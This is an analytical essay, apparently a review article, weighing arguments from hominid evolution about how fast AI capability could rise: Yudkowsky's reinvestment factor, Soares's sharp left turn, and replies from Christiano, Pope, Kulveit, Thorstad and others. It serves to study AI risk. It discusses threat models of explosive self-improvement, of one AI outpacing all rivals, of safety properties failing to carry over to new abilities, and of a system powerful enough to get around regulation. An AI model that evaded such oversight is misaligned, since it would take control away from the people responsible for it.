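In a population of 100,000, a new mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 768 generations if it does. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If later improvements to the brain had been worth much less than earlier ones, most of them would never have spread.

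This is a good argument about fitness but a weaker one about intelligence. If hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a slightly cleverer hominid could have had many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI trying to solve a scientific problem would get no such bonus for being slightly better.

### More efficient brains that grew

His most original argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to the immune system or other functions. Evolution tends towards a balance in which a little more energy would add about the same fitness wherever it went. If it would add more in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals who diverted energy from the brain to the immune system.

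Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth very little, selection will favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy will go to other parts of the body. For example, a hominid that can already outwit deer gains little from being even better at it. The brain should also shrink if extra tissue adds very little thinking, perhaps because one part of the brain is hard to scale up and limits the rest.

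Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and used more energy. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can lead people to light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before.

The example makes it unlikely that returns were falling steeply while brains were growing, but it does not show that better wiring made them grow. Even with the old wiring, a richer diet would have made a big brain easier to fuel, and a more complicated social life would have made it more useful.

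The hominid record also doesn't provide a growth curve for intelligence. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth of hominid brains as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but most of the difference between the two species probably lies in the wiring. He argues that if size had been enough, evolution would have got from *Australopithecus* to humans much sooner, because selection can change an organ's size quickly. The fossils do rule out a hundredfold increase in brain size, on top of better wiring, as a requirement for human intelligence. But Yudkowsky expected even a good formal model to answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or a no, and he did not claim to know how fast an intelligence explosion would go.

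### The reinvestment factor *k*

Yudkowsky borrows *k* from physics to describe a self-improving mind. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, it stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he considers an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find more improvements. On his simplified assumptions, it ends up 24% faster, then 24.8%, and never more than 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2. The table compares this with two other values of *k*, with the same first gain of 20% of the original speed.

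| Total gain after | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 rounds | 24% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 rounds | 24.8% | 54% | 73% |
| 10 rounds | 25% | 130% | 519% |
| 20 rounds | 25% | 176% | 3,734% |
| Limit | 25% | 200% | none |

When *k* is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of 20% / (1 − *k*). When *k* is above 1, the total has no ceiling until something changes *k*. After three rounds, the last two columns might not look very different.

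The table leaves out how long a round takes. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory would likewise improve much more slowly than one that can rewrite its own code or rent more computers, even if both have the same *k*. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer the quick investments.

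He therefore distinguishes three outcomes. If *k* is below 1, there is a "fizzle". If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If it is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky predicts that any self-improving system will either stall or improve explosively. A weak system finds the few improvements within its reach and stops. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to rewrite them. It became champion of the war game Traveller, but then it ran out of useful changes to make, and Lenat could not get it going again. A system intelligent enough to keep finding improvements gets better at finding them. Some systems would fall in between and improve slowly and steadily, but Yudkowsky thinks this range may be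 narrow, and that any system in it would be moving towards explosive improvement.

Yudkowsky also takes this history as evidence that one AI might leave all others behind. Hominids pulled away from chimpanzees partly because useful hominid mutations could not spread to chimpanzees. Hanson replied to the 2008 post that innovations do spread among humans, by imitation and communication, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. Yudkowsky answered in 2013 that AI projects may be too secretive, or their systems too different, to share improvements, and that very high returns would let the leader win before anyone could copy it. He also noted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which made him take more seriously the possibility of a world with many comparable AIs.

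### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares makes a second argument from human evolution, which doesn't depend on an AI redesigning itself. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in areas far from their training. These would include areas that let them reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. In a follow-up post, Soares describes the turn as a system sliding into a "capabilities well" once it gets close enough to general ability. He worries that whatever made the system safe would not carry over to the new areas as well as its abilities would.

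Humans are an example of such generality. As Yudkowsky notes, people play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers, and program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans can do calculus and build rockets because of abilities that natural selection favoured for other reasons.

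*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the structure of the argument, though Pope rejects it. Evolution was a slow outer process that built a much faster inner one, human thought, which soon produced far larger gains than evolution did. By analogy, gradient descent is the slow process, and it might build a system that learns far faster than gradient descent can teach it.

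An obvious reply is that humans gained their advantage by inventing culture, which can happen only once, and that AI systems have no comparable leap left to make because they already learn from human culture. Soares mentions this reply but does not refute it. He says only that people who refuse to believe in a hard problem will not solve it, which is true but is not evidence that the problem exists.

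Yudkowsky had taken the reply more seriously in 2013. He imagined a population whose ability to pass on knowledge rises from nothing to 1% of what is possible. That first step might matter more than the rise from 1% to 99%, in which case AIs would gain relatively little from communicating better than humans. He answered that humans may be barely over the threshold. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, and an AI might do both. He could believe that hominids had crossed important thresholds, but not that such a young species had crossed all of them. His argument makes further leaps plausible but does not indicate their size or timing.

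Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, also relies on thresholds. It is simpler than the 2013 argument and partly conflicts with it. The 2013 argument relies on steady returns over millions of years, which it projects forward to a mind that improves itself. In the threshold argument, steady improvement in the brain suddenly began to produce something new. These can both be true if the first is about brains and the second is about what brains achieve. But the threshold argument suggests that an ability's past growth may be a poor guide to its future growth, which would undermine the 2013 projection.

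### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the growth rates an intelligence explosion requires. He is responding to Chalmers and Bostrom, but most of his points also apply to the hominid argument.

He begins with how strong the claim is. In Bostrom's model, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

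d*I*/d*t* = effort / recalcitrance

If an AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*², and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad notes that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. In Bostrom's explosive version, the same increase takes less than 18 months.

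Steady or slightly accelerating progress under steady selection corresponds to constant or slightly falling recalcitrance. So even if Yudkowsky interprets the fossil record correctly, it supports exponential or slightly faster growth, at an unknown rate. That growth would be sudden only if each round of improvement were short, and his reasons for expecting short rounds are based on computers rather than hominid evolution.

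Thorstad doubts that recalcitrance would stay constant for long, because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

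The figure for Moore's law weakens the case less if, as in Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, the researchers run on the chips they are improving. Suppose chip speed doubled in the first two years. If the work never got harder, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series of doublings would fit within four years. An eighteenfold rise in research over 43 years means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. With that increase, the doublings would take 24 months, 14 months, 8 months and so on, and the series would still end in under five years. Research can therefore become much harder without stopping an explosion if the researchers speed up enough, although the calculation is not a forecast, since nothing grows to infinity.

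Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, no improvement to the rest can make the program more than ten times as fast. Similarly, faster chip designers would still have to wait for someone to mine the materials and build the factory. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would look for improvements that avoid such waits, mainly in its own software. He may be right, but the gains would then depend on how much the software can improve, and Thorstad thinks that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Yudkowsky also argues that physical limits are far off. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he estimates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster.

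Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

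The hominid record is some evidence against applying this to minds in general, since hominid brains only needed to grow about fourfold. Chess shows how much can come from software. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds.

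Thorstad asks for strong evidence that rapid growth would continue until machines were as far above humans as humans are above mice, and none of these replies provides it. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model that fitted past growth well implied that population would become infinite by 2026, but it did not predict the slowdown that followed.

### One lineage

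Chalmers supported his case by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad objects that this comparison shows how design ability relates to intelligence at only one point, and an early one, when the easy discoveries were still available. Hominid evolution covers a wider range of intelligence, but that range stops at the human level, and the prediction is about what happens above it.

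Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if progress became much harder right at the human level. Humans are the first species to reach this level, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a good reason to expect that abilities well above the human level are possible, but it doesn't show that progress stays equally easy for several orders of magnitude.

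Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nearly all the impressive evidence comes from a single species. The timing of the hard steps gives him a partial defence against the suspicion that humans were merely lucky, but people study hominids because hominids succeeded. By the reasoning of the 19% example, brains stop growing when a little more brain is no longer worth the energy it uses, as happened in the other apes. Human brains may have reached the same point. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky allows that the returns in fitness may have levelled off recently.

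He answers this in his discussion of slow AI projects. If one design stalls, developers will try others until one doesn't, so the fastest project matters more than the typical one. In that respect it is reasonable to study the winning lineage. But the answer works only if some design that developers have the resources to build has returns high enough to keep it from stalling. The success of hominids makes this more believable but not certain, since evolution tried a great many lineages over hundreds of millions of years before one became able to build rockets.

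## The case that the human leap had causes AI does not share

The most influential reply to the chimpanzee argument came from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. He accepts that humans became powerful very quickly by evolutionary standards, but he attributes this to a change in what natural selection favoured:

1. A chimpanzee's success in leaving descendants depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture.
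2. So there could be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things, and selection could leave them unused for a very long time.
3. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to pay, selection improved them quickly.
4. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they look for such changes from the start.
5. So AI should become useful more gradually than humans did.

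Selection could miss something as valuable as human intelligence partly because it doesn't respond to future benefits. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to the group. A hominid who invents a better trap and shows the neighbours how to build it helps feed their children as well as its own.

A graph of technological ability over time, using invented numbers, makes the third step clearer. For 500 million years, selection favours other things, and ability rises by 0.01 points per million years, for a total of 5 points. Then selection starts to favour ability, which rises by 20 points per million years for 5 million years, for a total of 100 points. If the graph is a metre wide, the second phase takes up the last centimetre and looks almost vertical. A graph of the last 5 million years alone would show a straight, sloping line.

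Christiano thinks AI development has been in the second phase from the beginning. A chimpanzee would be nearly useless as an employee, but chimpanzees were never selected for usefulness. Developers who could build a system with a chimpanzee's general ability would shape it for paid work, and it would be worth far more than a chimpanzee. If general ability turns out to be very valuable, developers will also accept slow or expensive systems to get some of it early. The first general systems should therefore be weak, and people should notice their effects well before any system surpasses humans.

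Christiano also argues that the human case can teach us only so much. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that selection worked as he describes and would have produced an abrupt rise even if intelligence itself improves smoothly. The probability of the rise is then at least *p* if intelligence improves smoothly and at most 1 if it improves in jumps, so observing the rise can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one third, odds of 1 to 4 become at most 3 to 4. But if *p* is 5%, the odds could rise twentyfold, so the limit matters only to people who already find his account fairly plausible.

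### How much a few genes changed

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in 2021. He agreed that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability. He thought GPT-3 was already broader than he would expect of an animal at a similar stage. But he also thought Christiano was explaining away the best evidence available and then returning to an assumption of smooth progress without ever having defended it.

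He restated the chimpanzee argument in terms of genes. Selection adds genes slowly, so relatively few of them separate humans from chimpanzees, yet those few put metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear engineering within reach, regardless of what selection was favouring at the time. He added that a partial design often has very little of the effect of a complete one. His examples were that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the moon.

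*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the related point that evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose very fast, the landscape it was searching probably has cliffs. A search that always heads in the steepest direction should reach a cliff sooner than one that wanders. One commenter answered on Christiano's behalf that evolution had been wandering until very recently, and simply made fast progress once it began to favour intelligence.

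The commenter is right that a few million years, or a couple of hundred thousand generations, leave plenty of room for gradual improvement in the brain. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what the improved brain could do, and it is hard to know how much of that to credit to genes, because humans 100,000 years ago had much the same genes but no metallurgy.

### Could developers overlook something simple?

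Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides human abilities into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees do fairly well at everything except the cultural skills. Ngo gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in such animals. Christiano's argument depends on this explanation. Ngo gives 40% to these skills being of little use to an animal without near-human abilities of other kinds, and 15% to their being too complex for such an animal to acquire.

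If cultural skills only become useful late, they may do so abruptly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*. The skill then lasts for an average of 1 / (1 − *q*) learners, so a small increase in *q* from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 learners to 20. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of surviving skills might still grow smoothly.

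Ngo also asks whether developers might miss something simple and powerful for a long time, as evolution perhaps did. AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple ones. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the other abilities emerge, which is roughly how GPT-3 got its abilities.

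Ngo put the chance that simple changes would make animals much better at culture at 50%, and the chance that developers will continually pursue all such changes to AI at 30%. One commenter noted that if Christiano's argument needs both, it has only a 15% chance of being right, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a sudden takeoff. Ngo replied that these were questions within questions within questions, and that he became less sure of their relevance at each level. His answer is reasonable, because refuting one argument for gradual progress does not show that progress will be sudden.

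Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had chosen the wrong questions. Simple changes could obviously make chimpanzees better at culture, he said, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. He also thought Christiano's argument didn't require developers to be cleverer than evolution. Even if developers were just as bad at searching, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra in order to study relativity and learns the algebra quickly. The student's knowledge of algebra jumps because the student had been studying physics until then, not because of any earlier mistake in studying algebra.

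Ngo replied that culture eventually increased fitness a great deal, so evolution could equally be described as optimising for fitness badly. To avoid a dispute over wording, he proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would advance much more smoothly than human ancestors did, if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

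Shah describes Christiano's argument more accurately than Ngo does, because the argument does depend on what is being selected for. But Ngo's worry about measurement still applies. A developer who rewards high test scores is selecting for test scores, so general ability could jump for the same reason the student's algebra did. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises the same objection and notes that AI researchers have mostly relied on narrow substitutes for intelligence.

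### Pope on lost learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human leap without any sudden improvement in the brain. An animal learns throughout its life, but on his account almost all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only its genes carry on, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly in each generation. Pope estimates the loss by supposing that a brain makes two small adjustments per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds:

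2 × 6 × 10⁸ = 1.2 billion adjustments per generation

Evolution makes one adjustment per generation. Humans began to pass some of what they learned on to their children. Pope calculates that even if they passed on only a ten-thousandth of it, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

This figure is very rough, because it assumes that one adjustment in a brain contributes at least as much as a generation of selection, and the ten-thousandth is a guess. It also fits recent history better than the Stone Age, when toolmakers produced similar handaxes for more than a million years. But the main idea does not depend on the exact ratio. Brains could improve gradually for a long time while achieving little, and then achieve far more once each generation could build on the last.

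To repeat this with AI, a developer would have to train a learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Nobody would train AI this way, because it would waste nearly all of the computing power. Researchers have tried milder versions, in which one learning process runs inside another. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

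Developers do lose something when they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that new models use so much more computation than old ones that the loss is small. For example, if each model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Recovering every bit of their training would be like making the latest run 25% larger, which is nothing like a gain of 100,000 times.

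Pope concludes that if we understand the cause of the human leap and AI development lacks that cause, then we can infer nothing from evolution about how fast AI will develop. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would have no reason to expect their own cars to explode.

Pope rejects the evolutionary case for Soares's sharp left turn but still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply at about the time they contribute more to it than people do. They could also seek out their own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects either process to cause a smaller jump than human culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders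 of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects gains in fewer fields at once and more opportunity to experiment beforehand.

A commenter thought Pope was too relaxed about systems that teach themselves. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman within days, and a general system that learned this way might also improve very quickly. Another commenter replied that developers could already build inefficient versions of such systems and would probably improve them gradually. On either view, how fast these systems improve depends on facts about machine learning that cannot be learned from evolution.

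### Kulveit on other kinds of inheritance

Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why humans leapt ahead, and the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that nobody knows. Animals pass on much more than genes. Their young imitate them, hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same. Kulveit considers this a powerful mechanism for imitation. If passing on a lifetime's learning was such a large advantage, and animals already had ways to do it, it is strange that only one species made the leap.

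Pope answered that these channels already carried as much as they could. A lion cub that learns to hunt from its mother has an advantage over one that must work it out alone, but it later passes on much the same techniques, so the advantage does not grow over generations. Stout and Hecht (2017) support parts of both positions. They write that animals reliably pass on behavioural traditions, but that researchers disagree about whether any species besides humans has cumulative culture, the kind that improves over generations.

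With this answer, Pope's description of how humans differ from other animals still holds, but the answer does not explain why human traditions began to improve. Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second kind of evolution. People copy ideas and techniques from each other, and once each idea led to more than one new copy on average, ideas could spread and compete as genes do, but much faster. This second kind of evolution could then have led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade.

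The human leap might have taken very little to start. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Human ancestors in that world could have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge and still have lacked those particular bits. Their rise would have begun abruptly when someone stumbled on the spell, even though they could transmit no more information than before.

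Kulveit also warns that present differences between humans and chimpanzees are a poor guide to what caused the human leap. Children learn from other people far better than young chimpanzees do, but thousands of generations of living with culture could have produced much of that difference. Cantlon (2024) notes that there is no consensus among theories based on general learning about what mechanism makes humans unique.

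Pope's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and he cannot yet dismiss evolution as evidence. Kulveit thinks that if AI could undergo something like the birth of culture, that would be a reason to expect a discontinuity. But he is sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including those about sudden progress.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is ability or resources that go unused until something makes them usable. On one account of human evolution, hominids slowly became better at learning by themselves until they knew enough to be worth copying. Learning from others then became an advantage, and larger brains, larger groups and better social learning reinforced one another. In a mathematical model by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, this can happen only under certain conditions, such as accurate copying and an environment where extra knowledge is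 beneficial.

This account poses a difficulty for Christiano's argument, because selection in the model favours useful knowledge throughout, yet progress still speeds up sharply. Shah found the account reasonably convincing and moved slightly towards expecting discontinuities in AI. But he doubted that the reasons animals need social learning would apply to AI. Animals have short lives, and in the model a brain's burden on the animal grows faster than the brain's size.

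Suppose that a brain of size *n* requires *n*² units of resources, and that each discovery takes one unit of size. A single brain that makes 100 discoveries requires 10,000 units of resources. A hundred brains that each make one discovery, and each use two more units of size to learn the rest from the others, require only 900 in total. If the resources required instead rise in proportion to size, as Shah expects for AI, the single learner requires 100 units and the group requires 300. The group may still finish sooner, since its members can work at the same time, but a developer with limited resources does not need a group to acquire the knowledge.

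*Is there a culture overhang* suggests that human culture is another reserve that AI could draw on. People have adapted culture over many generations to make it easy to learn, so an AI trained on it might quickly catch up with human knowledge and then slow down. A commenter instead predicted that GPT-3 could read a book about biased thinking without starting to look for biases in its own thinking, but that a system barely able to tell good ideas from bad ones might suddenly benefit from everything it had read. However, language models have been drawing on human culture from the start.

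A second possible reserve is what AI systems learn while people use them. Kulveit observed in 2023 that GPT-4 did not retain what a user had taught it once the user opened a new chat. This resembles the loss at an animal's death more closely than Pope allowed. A widely used model might solve millions of problems and retain almost nothing from them. Nobody knows how much of this would be worth keeping. Developers can already recover some of it by saving notes or training later models on old conversations, which makes it less likely that the whole reserve will be released at once.

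Computing power may be a more important reserve. Ngo points out that a good idea discovered late, when computers are much more powerful, could cause a bigger jump than the same idea discovered early. This holds if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects. If one can substitute for the other, steady growth in computing power should smooth out the gaps between ideas. Ngo's best guess is that the two used to be substitutes in AI and have been moving toward multiplying each other's effects.

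Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, develops the reply that humans could invent culture only once. Later minds can improve on human physics, but they cannot repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He adds that most of the change from chimpanzees to people today came after early humans, through culture. This is a good objection to treating the whole gap as a difference between individual brains, but it does not rule out AI taking other first steps, such as the direct copying of skills that Yudkowsky had in mind.

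### What would settle the dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky make different predictions about the world economy. Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, and would be wrong if the economy doubled in one year without first doubling over four years. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's largest effects out of the economy until a system is powerful enough to get around them. A four-year doubling driven by AI would therefore count against his view of takeoff, though he says it would not make him less worried about the outcome. The results of this test may come too late to help anyone prepare.

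Earlier evidence could come from how much each design change affects what AI can do. Christiano would have to concede a good deal if a small change turned a system of little practical value into one that outperformed people in many fields. Yudkowsky would have to concede as much if AIs became mediocre researchers years before they became excellent ones, since he expects the gap to be more like a month or an hour. Shah told Ngo he would find sudden progress much more believable if someone showed that developers are not really selecting for intelligence.

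Pope would have to concede if developers discovered that they had been discarding a large body of learning, and progress became thousands of times faster once they kept it. Kulveit would have to accept Pope's explanation if the archaeological record showed that people first became better at passing on what they knew, and that the other changes resulted from this.

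## The case that intelligence grows through groups

Pope and Kulveit disagree about how human culture began, but both think it played a large part in the human leap, and culture requires a group. Some researchers go further and argue that intelligence has usually grown by individuals joining into larger units, and that AI will grow this way too. If they are right, forecasters who imagine one machine pulling away from all the others are mistaken.

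Their biological model is the major transition, an idea of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In 1995 the two listed eight of these, starting with molecules that came to share a compartment and ending with human societies that have language. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, gives three features of such events:

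- Units that could once copy themselves independently can now do so only as part of a larger whole.
- The units divide up the work.
- New ways of storing and passing on information appear.

### Cells into bodies and insects into colonies

Single cells have evolved into groups at least 25 times, according to a count cited in *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022). Most of these groups are loose, and any member can leave and start another. An animal's cells cannot live alone, and most leave no descendants beyond the body they belong to. It is not obvious why natural selection would favour a cell that gives up its own line of descendants.

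The standard answer is Hamilton's rule. Helping spreads if

*b* × *r* (relatives) > *c* × *r* (own offspring)

Here *b* is the number of extra relatives the helper makes possible, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and *r* is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. All the cells of a body that grew from one fertilised egg are clones, so *r* is 1 on both sides. Selection then favours helping whenever *b* is larger than *c*.

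The volvocine algae show how groups can benefit from dividing labor. Their cells cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. In *Gonium*, every cell does both jobs and must switch between them, which limits the size of the group. In *Volvox*, some cells swim while others reproduce, and the groups grow larger and have more types of cell.

Mutations gradually make the cells of a body less alike, and a mutant that reproduces at the others' expense could spread. Starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage, because a body founded by a selfish mutant consists entirely of selfish cells and does badly against bodies whose cells cooperate. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lacks this protection, because separate cells gather to form its body. Some of them die to make a stalk, which helps the rest to spread as spores. The gathered cells have an average relatedness of 0.98,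 but even that allows lineages that avoid the stalk, and *Dictyostelium* has never become permanently multicellular.

Insect colonies are families rather than clones, so their members' interests differ more. On average, a young female is as closely related to her full brothers and sisters as to her own offspring (*r* = 0.5). Suppose she could raise four offspring alone or add five siblings by staying to help her mother. Helping would do more to spread her genes, because 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 is greater than 4 × 0.5 = 2. If her mother had mated equally with two males, the average relatedness among siblings would fall to 0.375, and helping would yield only about 1.9, less than the 2 from raising her own offspring. This fits the history that Bourke (2023) describes in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, where colonies with a distinct worker caste began with a single queen who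 had one mate.

Some conflict remains. Worker ants, bees and wasps can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and in some species the workers prevent one another from reproducing. Bourke argues that limiting such conflicts helped some colonies to become more complex, with queens and workers of very different sizes.

By this standard, human societies are at most partway through a transition, since people still have children of their own. *Human societal development* reports that some scientists have suggested since the 1990s that humanity is undergoing such a transition. The standard also has little to do with intelligence. Trees made the same transition from single cells to multicellular bodies as animals did, but they did not become intelligent. Connecting groups with intelligence requires a case where a group solves a problem that its members could not solve alone.

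### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

Honeybees are a well-studied case. In late spring or early summer, the queen and about half the workers of a strong colony leave the hive and settle on a branch in a cluster of up to 10,000 bees. They need a new home, preferably a hollow of at least 20 litres with a small entrance several metres above the ground. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how a few hundred scouts, rather than the queen, choose the site while the other bees sit still and save energy.

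The scouts search separately and may find a dozen or more sites. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle and length of the run indicate the site's direction and distance. After a first visit to an excellent site, a scout may dance 100 circuits or more, compared with about a dozen for a mediocre one.

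Other scouts follow the dance and fly to the site, but they inspect it before they dance for it themselves. Each scout keeps returning to her site and dances about 15 fewer circuits after each visit, which amplifies the effect of differences in site quality. A scout that starts with 90 circuits dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one that starts with 30 dances 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance therefore becomes a sevenfold difference in total circuits. The better site also gains more recruits, who recruit others in turn.

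Scouts also interrupt bees that dance for rival sites. A scout may butt the dancer with her head and give a short buzz, and a dancer that receives enough of these signals stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and colleagues (2012) gave two swarms a choice of two identical boxes and marked the visitors to each box with a different colour. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from supporters of the other box and 24 from supporters of their own. A mathematical model suggested that these interruptions keep a swarm from getting stuck between equally good sites.

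Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, put the whole process into one equation. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of scouts committed to site *i* and *x*ᵤ the share that are uncommitted. Then:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *γ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ − *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *β*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

The four terms stand for scouts that discover the site, scouts that abandon it, scouts recruited to it by dancers, and scouts silenced by supporters of every other site *j*. Better sites have higher rates of discovery and recruitment and a lower rate of abandonment.

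The decision comes when enough scouts are at one site together. Swarms begin to prepare for flight once about 15 bees are visible at a box, which means about 150 are visiting it in all. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested whether this quorum triggers the move by putting five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and took longer to reach the quorum at any one of them. The four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. After the quorum, scouts return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

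The method works well. Swarms offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box chose the large one in four trials out of five, though no bee had to compare all five boxes or count the votes. But natural selection has had a very long time to adjust the rules the bees follow. In a computer model, a smaller quorum made swarms decide faster but choose wrongly more often, and dances that faded too slowly led to split decisions. A group of capable individuals with poorly chosen rules might do much worse than a swarm. The task is also narrow. Swarms choose well among the hollows they find, but they don't build better ones or teach later swarms to do so.

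Seeley and colleagues point out that brains seem to decide in a similar way. Populations of neurons accumulate evidence and inhibit one another until one population reaches a threshold, which settles the decision. The comparison makes it plausible that a group can work like a mind, but it also makes "group" harder to define, because a single brain would count as a group of neurons.

### The plural intelligence explosion

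Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply this way of thinking to AI. They say that the usual picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier rises in intelligence came from new social units, and not from better individual brains.
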